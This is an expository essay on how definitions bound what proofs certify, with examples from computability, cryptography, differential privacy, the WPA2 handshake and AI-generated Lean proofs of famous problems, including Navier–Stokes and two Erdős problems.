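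A general method can also find such omissions. If the functions in the class are listed as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 differs from every function on the list, so it is not in the class, yet anyone who can compute the list can compute g. Kleene later recalled that he tried this on the λ-definable functions, saw that it would not work, and became a supporter of Church's proposal overnight. The method fails because some λ-expressions run forever on some inputs and no procedure can filter them all out, so nobody can compute the list.

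Gödel instead suggested writing down axioms that express the accepted properties of computation and seeing what followed. In lectures that spring he also defined the general recursive functions, whose values one derives step by step from a set of equations. Church and Kleene proved that these are exactly the λ-definable functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* explains that Church's 1936 paper draws on both notions. Gödel remained unconvinced, although one of the two definitions was his own. The equivalence does not show that either definition covers every computable function, because both could leave out the same ones.

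Alan Turing's 1936 paper started from a person calculating on squared paper, and asked what she can do in a single step:

- She can tell only finitely many symbols apart. If there were infinitely many, some would look too much alike.
- She can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Nobody sees immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- She has only finitely many relevant states of mind. If she takes a break, she can leave herself a note explaining how to go on, and the note can replace the state of mind.
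- What she sees and her state of mind determine her next move, which is to change a symbol, look at a nearby square or enter a new state.

A finite table can list what she does for each combination of state and symbols, and a simple machine can follow the table. So if these observations are right, a Turing machine can compute anything she can.

Turing proved in an appendix that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions, so his definition picked out no new class of functions. But he also gave a reason to think that it left out no calculable function, and readers could check that reason against their own experience of doing arithmetic. Gödel wrote to the logician Georg Kreisel in the 1960s that only Turing's paper had completely convinced him. Later logicians have tried to turn Turing's analysis into a proof, but any such proof needs premises about calculation that somebody has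 to accept.

A proof checker could not have settled which definition of "procedure" was right. In 1936 Church and Turing each proved that no procedure decides which formulas of first-order logic are provable. If we replace "procedure" with "primitive recursive function", the theorem is still true and the checker still accepts a proof of it. But the new theorem would not justify giving up the search for a method, because some computable functions, such as Ackermann's, are not primitive recursive.

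### A specification for sorting

Everyday programming has the same problem on a smaller scale. Richard Lipton gives the example of a sorting program in *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* (2010). Someone he asked gave two requirements: the output must contain the same records as the input, and their keys must be in order. Suppose a user sorts the records Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Alice Jones by last name and then by first name. The two Alices have the same first name, so under this specification Alice Smith may come before Alice Jones, even though the user wanted Alice Jones first. The missing requirement is stability, which means that records with equal keys keep their earlier order.

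A reader of Lipton's post objected that anyone who wants a stable sorting algorithm should ask for one. That is fair, since many uses don't need stability. But a user who needs stability without realizing it won't find that out from a proof that the program meets the other two requirements.

Lipton recommends gaining confidence in a definition by showing that very different definitions are equivalent to it and by checking that its consequences are the ones people expected. Equivalence does not persuade everyone, as Gödel's reaction shows.

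### Defining secrecy

A specification for an encryption scheme is harder to write, because it has to cover whatever an adversary might try. According to Rogaway's *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), cryptographers before 1982 designed schemes and attacked them, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it.

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, describes several failed attempts to define secure encryption. One requires that nobody can work out the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged satisfies this. Another requires that nobody can recover the whole message from the ciphertext, the encrypted text. A scheme that encrypts the second half of each message and sends the first half in the clear can satisfy that. These schemes are artificial, but Goldreich writes that they are related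 to real stories in which people built schemes, correctly proved that they met definitions of this kind, and later saw them broken.

Public-key encryption has a further difficulty because anyone can encrypt using the receiver's public key, though only the receiver can decrypt. Suppose the message is a vote, either "yes" or "no", and the scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can learn the vote without decrypting anything, by encrypting both words herself and seeing which result matches the ciphertext she intercepted.

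Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, proposed a much stronger goal: an adversary who sees the ciphertext should obtain no information about the message. They called this semantic security. To state it precisely, let n be the length of the key, let pk be the public key, and let f be any function of the message, such as "is this salary above 50,000?" Someone who has not seen the ciphertext does best by guessing the likeliest value of f(m). Let p be the probability that this guess is right. A scheme is semantically secure if, for every efficient adversary A, every f and every distribution of messages of a given length,

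Pr[A(pk, Enc(m)) = f(m)] ≤ p + negl(n).

Here "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and negl(n) is a quantity that, for every c, eventually becomes smaller than 1/nᶜ. If half of all salaries are above 50,000, an efficient adversary who reads an encrypted salary and guesses whether it is above 50,000 can be right only negligibly more than half the time.

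This definition is hard to work with because it covers every f and every distribution. Cryptographers usually prefer an equivalent one, in the form of a game:

1. The adversary receives the public key and chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
2. A referee flips a coin to choose b = 0 or b = 1 and gives the adversary an encryption of m_b.
3. The adversary outputs 0 or 1 as a guess at b.

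Her advantage is

Adv(A) = Pr[A outputs 1 | b = 1] − Pr[A outputs 1 | b = 0].

An adversary who guesses at random has advantage 0, and one who is always right has advantage 1. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage. This definition shows why the failed ones were inadequate. The adversary can beat the scheme that leaves the first half of the message in the clear every time by picking two messages whose first halves differ. She can beat any scheme without randomness by encrypting m₀ herself and comparing the result with the ciphertext she was given.

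A short argument shows why the two definitions agree. Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of m₀ and m₁ apart with advantage a. Let the message m be m₀ or m₁ with equal probability, and let f(m) indicate which one it is. A guess made without the ciphertext is right half the time, but the adversary's guess is right with probability 1/2 + a/2, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

In the other direction, suppose A can find f(m) from the ciphertext with probability p + δ. To win the game, draw m₀ and m₁ independently, run A on the ciphertext, and output 1 if the answer equals f(m₁). When the ciphertext contains m₁, this happens with probability p + δ. When it contains m₀, the answer has nothing to do with m₁, so it matches f(m₁) with probability at most p. The advantage is therefore at least δ. (If f is hard to compute, one can fix a suitable pair of messages in advance and write the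 value of f(m₁) into the program.)

*The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) shows that three very different formal definitions of security, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Andrew Yao, are equivalent. In Lipton's terms, this is good evidence that the definition is right. *Psst—It's The Definition*, by Lipton and Kenneth Regan, attributes Goldwasser and Micali's Turing Award mostly to the definition and not to any deep theorem, though it adds that the definition needed some work afterwards.

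### Why eavesdropping was not enough

In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali also constructed a scheme and proved that it meets their definition, under an assumption about a problem in number theory. The public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and a carefully chosen y that is not a square modulo N. To encrypt the bit 0, the sender picks a random r and sends r² modulo N. To encrypt 1, she sends y·r² modulo N. The receiver knows the primes and can use them to tell squares from non-squares. The assumption is that nobody else can do so efficiently.

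Suppose an adversary intercepts a ciphertext and multiplies it by y. An encryption of 0 becomes y·r², which is an encryption of 1. An encryption of 1 becomes y²·r² = (y·r)², which is an encryption of 0. So she can reverse somebody's vote without learning what it was. This does not contradict the proof, because semantic security covers only eavesdroppers, who read ciphertexts without altering them.

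Cryptographers responded with a stronger game, in which the adversary may also ask for the decryption of ciphertexts she chooses. Moni Naor and Moti Yung (1990) let her ask before she sees the referee's ciphertext. Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon (1991) let her keep asking afterwards about any other ciphertext. The adversary always wins this last version against Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, because she can multiply the referee's ciphertext by y, ask for the decryption, and reverse the answer.

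The stronger definition lets an adversary have messages decrypted. Goldreich recalls that people once considered unrestricted attacks of this kind contrived, and that such attacks later harmed real systems. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some web servers in effect allowed this kind of attack, because their error messages revealed whether a decrypted message had the right format. Around a million queries were enough to decrypt a recorded session. The stronger definition was already in print by then, but many engineers had not thought they needed it.

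### Obfuscation: a natural definition that nothing satisfies

Sometimes a theorem does rule out a definition, by showing that nothing satisfies it. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs so that they still work but their code is useless to a reader. The natural definition compares the rewritten code with a sealed box that people can run but not open. Whatever an adversary A can learn from the code O(P), some efficient simulator S should be able to learn just by running P on inputs of its choice:

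|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ negl(n),

where S^P means that S can run P but not read it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues, Goldreich among them, proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. The core of their counterexample is a pair of programs containing two random secret strings, α and β:

- C(x) returns β if x = α, and otherwise returns 0.
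- D(Q) runs the program Q on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and otherwise 0.

Anyone who has the code of both programs can give C to D as input and get 1. This works however thoroughly the code has been scrambled, because the scrambled C still returns β on α. Someone who has only the boxes cannot do this. She can try inputs to C, but with 2ⁿ possible values for α she will almost certainly see only zeros, so she cannot distinguish C from a program that always returns 0, for which D would return 0. The code therefore reveals something that the boxes do not. Barak and his colleagues combined C and D into a single program, which took extra work for programs that accept only fixed-size inputs.

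The same paper suggested a weaker definition. If P₀ and P₁ have the same size and compute the same function, their obfuscated versions should be hard to tell apart:

|Pr[A(O(P₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(P₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

This is called indistinguishability obfuscation, and at first it looked nearly useless, because it does not guarantee that anything in particular stays hidden. In 2007, Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum gave a reason to take it seriously. Suppose some other method hides a secret in P by rewriting it as P′. P and P′ compute the same function, so if P is first padded to the size of P′, their obfuscated versions look alike. The obfuscated P′ reveals no more than P′ does, so the obfuscated P hides the secret too.

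In 2013 Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate construction. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters then used the definition to build deniable encryption, which cryptographers had wanted since 1997. It lets a sender later claim convincingly to have sent a different message. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai gave a construction based on much better understood assumptions. The 2001 proof had ruled out the natural definition, but it gave no indication that the weaker one would be so fruitful, and people took twelve years to discover this.

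### Differential privacy

Research on privacy in statistics went through a similar change. For a long time, organisations that published data about people removed the names. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a data set without names by matching birth date, sex and postcode against a list of voters. She and Pierangela Samarati proposed k-anonymity, which requires every record to agree with at least k − 1 others on such identifying details.

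This definition also fails to protect you if all k people in your group have the same illness, because anyone who knows you are in the group then knows your illness. Other researchers required the illnesses in each group to vary. But suppose two hospitals treat the same patient and each publishes its data under these rules. If only one illness appears in both of the patient's groups, the two releases together reveal it. Each repair dealt with a known attack, much as the students in Lakatos's dialogue dealt with one awkward solid at a time.

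In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had suggested the more ambitious goal that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. This is close to semantic security. Cynthia Dwork showed in 2006 that no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal. Suppose you know that Alice is two inches shorter than the average woman in her country. Once the average is published in a survey, you can work out Alice's height, even if she never took part.

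That example suggested comparing the results with Alice's data and without it. In 2006 Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition now called differential privacy. Let M be a randomised method of answering questions about a data set. M is ε-differentially private if, for all data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and for every set S of possible outputs,

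Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent. An old technique for asking embarrassing survey questions satisfies the definition with a larger ε. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A single answer doesn't prove much, but the researcher can still estimate the overall rate. If a fraction q of people would truthfully say "yes", then on average a fraction 1/4 + q/2 will say it, so if 40 percent of people say "yes", that suggests a true rate of 30 percent.

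The inequality does not depend on voter lists or any other outside information, so it holds whatever the adversary already knows. The definition also covers repeated releases, since publishing two results with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ is at worst (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. These properties explain why differential privacy has largely displaced the earlier definitions in research.

Differential privacy still depends on a choice about what privacy means. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a known smoker more. Differential privacy does not count this as a violation, because the study would have reached the same result without his data. The privacy parameter ε is also a choice, since no theorem fixes its value. The US Census Bureau used a slightly relaxed version of the definition for its 2020 census and set ε at 19.61 for the main redistricting data. At that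 value e^ε is over 300 million, so the worst-case guarantee is very weak, although protection in practice may be much stronger.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

A correct proof about an incomplete definition can reassure people for years. WPA2, the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks have used, begins with a "four-way handshake", in which a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof that the handshake was correct. Other researchers had proved that the encryption used afterwards was secure, provided that a number called a nonce never repeats under the same key.

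In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published a serious flaw in WPA2 that was consistent with the security proofs for both its handshake and its encryption. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that the handshake had been proved to keep the key private and confirm each side's identity, and it still did both. But the model did not specify when a device should install the key, that is, start using it. Installing a key also resets the nonce, so nonces could repeat if a device installed the same key more than once. The encryption proof assumed that nonces would not repeat, but nobody had required the handshake to guarantee this.

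The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that the handshake proof seemed correct and that apparently nobody had looked closely at the two parts together. He also blamed the IEEE, the standards body, for making its documents hard to obtain and for never formally describing the states a device goes through.

Repairing the protocol without a fuller definition was difficult. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures supported only by an informal argument, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different fix. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found variants of the attack that defeated both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to reveal the flaw. It covers the handshake, the encryption and a power-saving mode, all of which interact. Such models had usually assumed that an attacker needs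 the key to read an encrypted message, so in those models a repeated nonce did no harm. Cremers and colleagues dropped that assumption and proved that a later set of patches gives the guarantees claimed for the protocol.

### What such proofs are worth

Even before the Wi-Fi flaw came to light, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued that cryptographers trusted proofs too much. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they said that the theorem-proof style of mathematics was often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently led to confusing and misleading papers. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), they reported surprising uncertainty about which definitions were right and found that even elegant ones failed to account for many types of attack.

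Paul Kocher had given good evidence for this in 1996, when he showed that some secret keys can be recovered by measuring how long a device takes to use them. The standard security games do not include this timing. Rogaway, who has spent much of his career writing such definitions, agrees that the usual model leaves out the time real computers take, the power they use and the radiation they leak.

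In his reply to the earlier paper, Goldreich called its critique "reactionary". He mainly argues that a designer's intuition is a particularly bad guide, because an adversary acts after the designer has finished and looks for something the designer did not expect. He blames the definitions for the schemes that were broken despite having proofs. In his view, the change in the early 1980s was in what cryptographers proved, not in their use of rigorous proofs.

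This is a good defence of proofs, but it depends entirely on the definitions. Goldreich accepts that rigorous analysis cannot justify them completely. He writes that the suitability of a model is a matter of intuition, and that the most fundamental concepts of a discipline also owe their status to intuition. He and his opponents disagree less about whether a proof can certify its own definitions than the tone of their exchange suggests.

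Rogaway argues, more practically, that precise definitions make mistakes easier to find. His example is authenticated encryption, which keeps a message secret and also prevents anyone from forging one. Engineers had wanted this for decades, but nobody defined it until about 2000, because people assumed they could just combine a method for secrecy with a method for authenticity. Some ways of combining them are insecure. The US National Security Agency then released its own scheme, which Rogaway broke in less than a day and another team also broke right away. He credits the definition, which made it fairly obvious where the scheme would fail. This is his account of his own success, but the second team's result supports it. The Wi-Fi designers made a similar mistake when they combined two sound parts without defining what the whole had to achieve.

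Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* defends the Wi-Fi proofs on the grounds that they deliberately covered only certain behaviour, and that a careful reader could have used their limits to decide where to look next. The company also admits that researchers are tempted to announce that they have "proved this protocol secure" when they have proved something narrower. Galois sells formal verification, so it has an interest in this defence, but the point about limits is right. A precise definition makes it possible to find a gap, but someone still has to look for it, and this flaw was discovered twelve years after the proof.

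Rogaway's own definitions have needed correction. He and Mihir Bellare published one for protocols that give two parties a shared key for a single session. Soon afterwards Rackoff gave an example of a protocol that met the definition but was unsafe for some uses of the key. The definition had required the adversary's test of whether she could recognise the key to be her last move, and removing that requirement fixed the problem. From such experiences Rogaway concludes that complicated definitions usually contain poor choices or errors at first, and that the best measure of a definition is how many people use it and whether they say interesting things with it. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012) he adds that people invent definitions rather than discover them.

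Defenders of rigorous definitions also disagree about which ones to use. Many practical schemes have been proved secure only in the random-oracle model, in which everyone, including the adversary, can consult a perfectly random function. Engineers substitute an ordinary hash function, a fixed public program that scrambles its input. Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed a scheme that is secure in the model but insecure when any real function replaces the random one. Goldreich concludes that the model has done more harm than good and that cryptographers should abolish it, or at least stop treating it as more than a sanity check. Rogaway replies to such critics that the standard model is unrealistic too, and that the random-oracle model has produced simpler and more efficient schemes. Both men accept the counterexample and the proofs but disagree about whether the model is worth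 using.

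## The reply that definitions used only inside a proof need no human judge

In cryptography, the disputed definitions appear in the theorem itself, so nobody can know what a proof guarantees without judging them. Many famous problems can be stated without such definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, although Andrew Wiles's proof depends on concepts that took mathematicians most of the twentieth century to develop. If a machine proved such a theorem using strange concepts of its own, it seems nobody would have to approve them.

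### The elimination argument

This reply rests on eliminability. Suppose people already understand a statement S in a language L, and a checker accepts a proof of S that introduces new terms D₁, …, Dₙ, each defined using only L and the terms before it.

We can replace these terms with their definitions one at a time, from Dₙ back to D₁. This ends after n rounds, because no definition refers to itself or to a later one. S contains none of the new terms, so it stays the same, and the result is a proof of S in L.

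Anyone who trusts the axioms and the checker therefore has as much reason to believe S as if the proof had contained no new concepts. The auxiliary definitions may be ugly, pointless or badly named, but people only have to read the definitions used in S.

Not every definition in Lean is an abbreviation. An inductive definition, such as the definition of the natural numbers as everything reachable from 0 by adding 1, introduces new objects, so there is nothing to replace it with. The reply still holds in a slightly different form. In his 2019 Master's thesis, Mario Carneiro interpreted an earlier version of Lean's logic in set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. If we accept those axioms, any theorem about ordinary numbers proved in that logic is true of them, whatever objects the proof introduces.

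*Comparator*, a tool that the developers of Lean built for AI mathematics competitions, implements this argument. Besides running the kernel, it checks that everything the theorem's statement depends on is the same in the submitted solution as in a trusted "challenge" file. It doesn't need to compare the solution's auxiliary definitions with anything, however many there are.

### What unfolding costs

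The argument shows that a proof without the new terms exists, but that proof may be too long to write out. Let t₁(x) = x + x, let t₂(x) = t₁(x) + t₁(x), and continue up to t₃₀. These thirty definitions fit on one page. But t₃₀(x) unfolds into two copies of t₂₉(x), then four of t₂₈(x), and finally 2³⁰ copies of x, or about 1.07 billion. At 3,000 characters a page, the x's alone would fill about 358,000 pages.

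Real definitions can be even longer when unfolded. In 2002 the logician Adrian Mathias calculated that the definition of the number 1 in the *Theory of Sets* unfolds into 4,523,659,424,929 symbols. The book is by Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from first principles. With the definition of the ordered pair from a later edition, the total rises to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴. A proof checker can handle such definitions because it unfolds a term only when a step requires it, and can store a repeated expression once.

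Sometimes new terms shorten a proof in ways that go beyond abbreviation. The pigeonhole principle says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a hole to themselves if there are only n holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the inference rule that needs exponentially long proofs for the chessboard puzzle, also needs proofs of this principle that grow exponentially with n. But Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that the proofs grow only polynomially if the prover may introduce new symbols as names for combinations of old ones. Nobody knows whether naming shortens proofs nearly as much in the stronger systems of propositional logic that textbooks use.

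Lemmas, which are intermediate theorems that one proves once and then uses repeatedly, can shorten proofs much more. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that one can remove every lemma from a proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found theorems with short proofs whose lemma-free versions are at least as long as a tower of twos. The first four towers are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth has 19,729 digits. Definitions contribute to this saving because many lemmas are hard to state without them.

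### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos gave an example that fits on one page. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), he considers an object 1, an operation s that takes each object to the next, a function f and a property D. The premises are:

- f(n, 1) = s1
- f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)
- f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))
- 1 has D
- if x has D, then sx has D

The conclusion is that f(ssss1, ssss1) has D. If the objects are the positive whole numbers, this means that f(5, 5) has D, which is obviously true because 1 has D and whenever a number has D, so does the next.

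The difficulty is the size of f(5, 5). The first three rules make f(1, x) equal to 2x, f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, and f(3, x) a tower of x twos. The value f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. One could start at 1 and apply the last premise until reaching f(5, 5), but no physical computer could finish. Lemmas shorten the derivation, but Boolos proved that any derivation in a standard system of first-order logic still has at least f(4, 4) symbols.

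Two new concepts make the proof short. Call an object *natural* if it belongs to every set that contains 1 and also contains sx whenever it contains x. Call n *good* if, for every natural x, f(n, x) is natural and has property D.

- 1 is good. The value f(1, 1) is s1, which is natural and has D, and each later value is two steps further on.
- If n is good, so is sn. Again f(sn, 1) is s1. And if f(sn, x) is natural and has D, then so does f(sn, sx), because it equals f(n, f(sn, x)) and n is good.

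So every natural number is good, including 5, and f(5, 5) has D.

Boolos's proof is short partly because it uses a logic stronger than first-order logic, so his example is not evidence that names alone can shorten a proof this much. The definition of "natural" refers to every set of objects, which first-order logic cannot do, so unfolding it does not produce a first-order proof. Such a proof does exist, because Gödel showed in 1929 that first-order logic can prove everything that follows from first-order premises, but it is too long for anyone to write down.

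In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2023), Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to automated theorem provers that can reason about sets. The provers found a short proof, including the lemmas, but only after people had supplied suitable definitions. So definitions matter greatly in finding a proof, but this doesn't refute the reply, because a checker can confirm the result without assessing whether the definitions are "good" or "natural".

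### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is the clearest real case. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,  ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the problem one of its million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Its official statement, by Charles Fefferman, offers four alternatives. (A) and (B) say that smooth flows stay smooth for ever, in all of space or in a periodic setting. (C) and (D) say that they can break down, and allow an outside force.

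On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of (C) and (D). About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started, and producing the Lean version took another 17 hours. The main theorem of OpenAI's accompanying manuscript, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, uses only terms that a mathematician in 2000 would have understood: for every ν > 0, there is a smooth force, acting in a bounded region for a limited time, and a flow that starts from rest and whose speed becomes unbounded as t approaches 1, while its energy stays bounded.

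The proof introduces many terms of its own. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if we define the force f as whatever the left-hand side adds up to. The hard part is keeping f smooth while the speed goes to infinity. OpenAI uses a vortex whose core shrinks as the remaining time τ goes to zero. Its radius is proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2 − h), and its speed to τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a positive number below 1/100. The core's volume is then proportional to τ^(3/2 − h). Multiplying by the speed squared gives an energy proportional to τ^(1/2 − 3h), which goes to zero even though the speed goes to infinity.

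A ring-shaped region surrounds the core, and beyond it lies the "heat exterior", where fluid circles the axis and slows by viscosity alone, so it needs no force. In the ring, the flow would need an unbounded force, but two families of small oscillations supply the missing momentum instead. The "admissible stress cone" is the condition under which they can do so. Neither term appears in the theorem, so someone who thinks both concepts are badly chosen still has no reason to doubt the result.

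A person still has to check the definitions in a theorem's statement. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean code, identifies its two theorems with Fefferman's alternatives (C) and (D) and refers readers to challenge files for Comparator. Comparator can confirm that the code proves the statements in those files, but someone has to compare those statements with Fefferman's text.

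Mathematicians mostly accepted the result without learning much from it. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that, because the Lean code compiled, the community seemed to agree that the proof was correct, but that the 166-page manuscript "doesn't teach us much" and does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Cade Metz of the New York Times that the effort of solving a problem is often instructive, and compared the AI system to a machine that lifts weights for you at the gym (*OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, 2026).

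The mismatch between the manuscript and the Lean code makes it riskier to learn from the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give two examples in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, though they do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. Lemma 8.6 of the manuscript bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. A later bound on the effect of pressure has a different formula and a different proof in the Lean code.

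They also show how such differences can arise. Someone gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true, but the original argument is still wrong.

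All of this is harmless for the elimination argument, because the Lean code is a complete proof by itself. But another mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in her own work has to know its exact statement, which includes the definitions that were auxiliary in OpenAI's theorem. Checking the main theorem does not establish whether the manuscript's version of the lemma is true.

The official review will take years, because the Clay Institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. The European Mathematical Society wrote on 10 September that the problem "may finally have been resolved" (*EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement*, 2026). A day later the Clay Institute said it had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.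 OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument, Hindustan Times reports.

Even a faithful version of (C) doesn't address whether a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it, which many people wanted to know. On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet released, so nobody else could fully check the claim.

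People divided the work as the reply recommends for another of OpenAI's results. In October 2026 the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object, which is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said they were satisfied. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

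### When the statement is wrong

The reply depends on the assumption that somebody has read the statement correctly, which can fail even for an elementary problem. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, a formal version of problem 124 from a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. The formal version came from Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind project. Aristotle returned a Lean proof, but the formal statement differed from the intended problem in two ways.

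The problem starts with different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the dᵢ, with each power of each dᵢ used at most once.

One error was in the Lean code, which required the sum of fractions to equal 1. That left out cases such as 3, 4 and 5, where the sum is 13/12. Alexeev noticed this, and Aristotle proved the corrected version too.

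The other error came from Erdős himself. In a 1996 paper, he and three co-authors had asked about sums that leave out the small powers, including d⁰ = 1, and had required that the dᵢ have no common factor. When Erdős repeated the problem later, he left out this restriction. With 1 allowed, the proof is short. List all the powers of all the dᵢ in increasing order, and suppose that x comes next. For each d, the powers already on the list add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵐ is the first power of d not yet listed and so is at least x. Adding these totals gives at least

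(x − 1) · (1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)) ≥ x − 1.

So if the earlier powers can make every number up to their total, adding x leaves no gap. Every positive whole number, not just every large one, is therefore such a sum.

Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved a version of the problem and that the 1996 conjecture remained open. The checker had worked correctly, and translating Erdős's later words more carefully would not have helped, because someone had to know what he had originally meant to ask.

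Problem 728 had a similar loophole. The problem is, roughly, to find infinitely many a, b and n such that a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, where a and b are at least a fixed fraction of n and a + b exceeds n by a multiple of log n. The literal statement allows b = n. Then a + b − n = a, so the two products are identical and the divisibility is trivial. Contributors to the website worked out that a and b should also stay below cn for some fixed c < 1. GPT-5.2 and Aristotle solved that version in January 2026.

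Formal versions of the Millennium problems have had faults too. In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that he thought a formal Navier–Stokes statement was wrong, pointing out that it gave each solution a time T that was a real number, and therefore finite. If a solution only has to last until some finite T, existence is easy to prove, because mathematicians have long known that smooth flows last for a short time.

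The repository *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* documents worse problems in its sketch of the Yang–Mills question. A two-dimensional toy model satisfies the sketch's existence statement. Until September 2026, one of the axioms was also contradictory, so no theory could have met the definition. Even stating the Yang–Mills question takes a long series of definitions, so the reply saves much less human judgment here.

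People can do this checking when they take it seriously. Hindustan Times reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified on 21 November that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis were correct. Another of its articles, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, says that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming the statement. The first article is probably more reliable on this point because it quotes the joint certificate directly.

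### When there is no familiar statement

The elimination argument starts from a statement S that people already understand. Sometimes no such statement exists, as with Hilbert's tenth problem before logicians had defined "procedure".

Eliminability does not remove this difficulty. If we unfold Turing's definition, "no procedure exists" becomes a long sentence about whole numbers, which a mathematician of 1900 could in principle have read. The old language could therefore express the theorem, but people had no reason to think that this sentence, out of infinitely many, expressed what Hilbert had asked. Turing's analysis of a person calculating gave them that reason, and a proof of the sentence could not have done so.

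Comparator's instructions give an example of the same difficulty. A challenge can leave a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose the solver must define a statement called ChallengeSolution and prove that the Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when ChallengeSolution is. The person who set the challenge wants "true" or "false", but a solver can define ChallengeSolution as the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every solution that fills in a definition. Researchers who tested AI on Grothendieck's vanishing theorem avoided such tricks by writing the statement by hand in existing terms.

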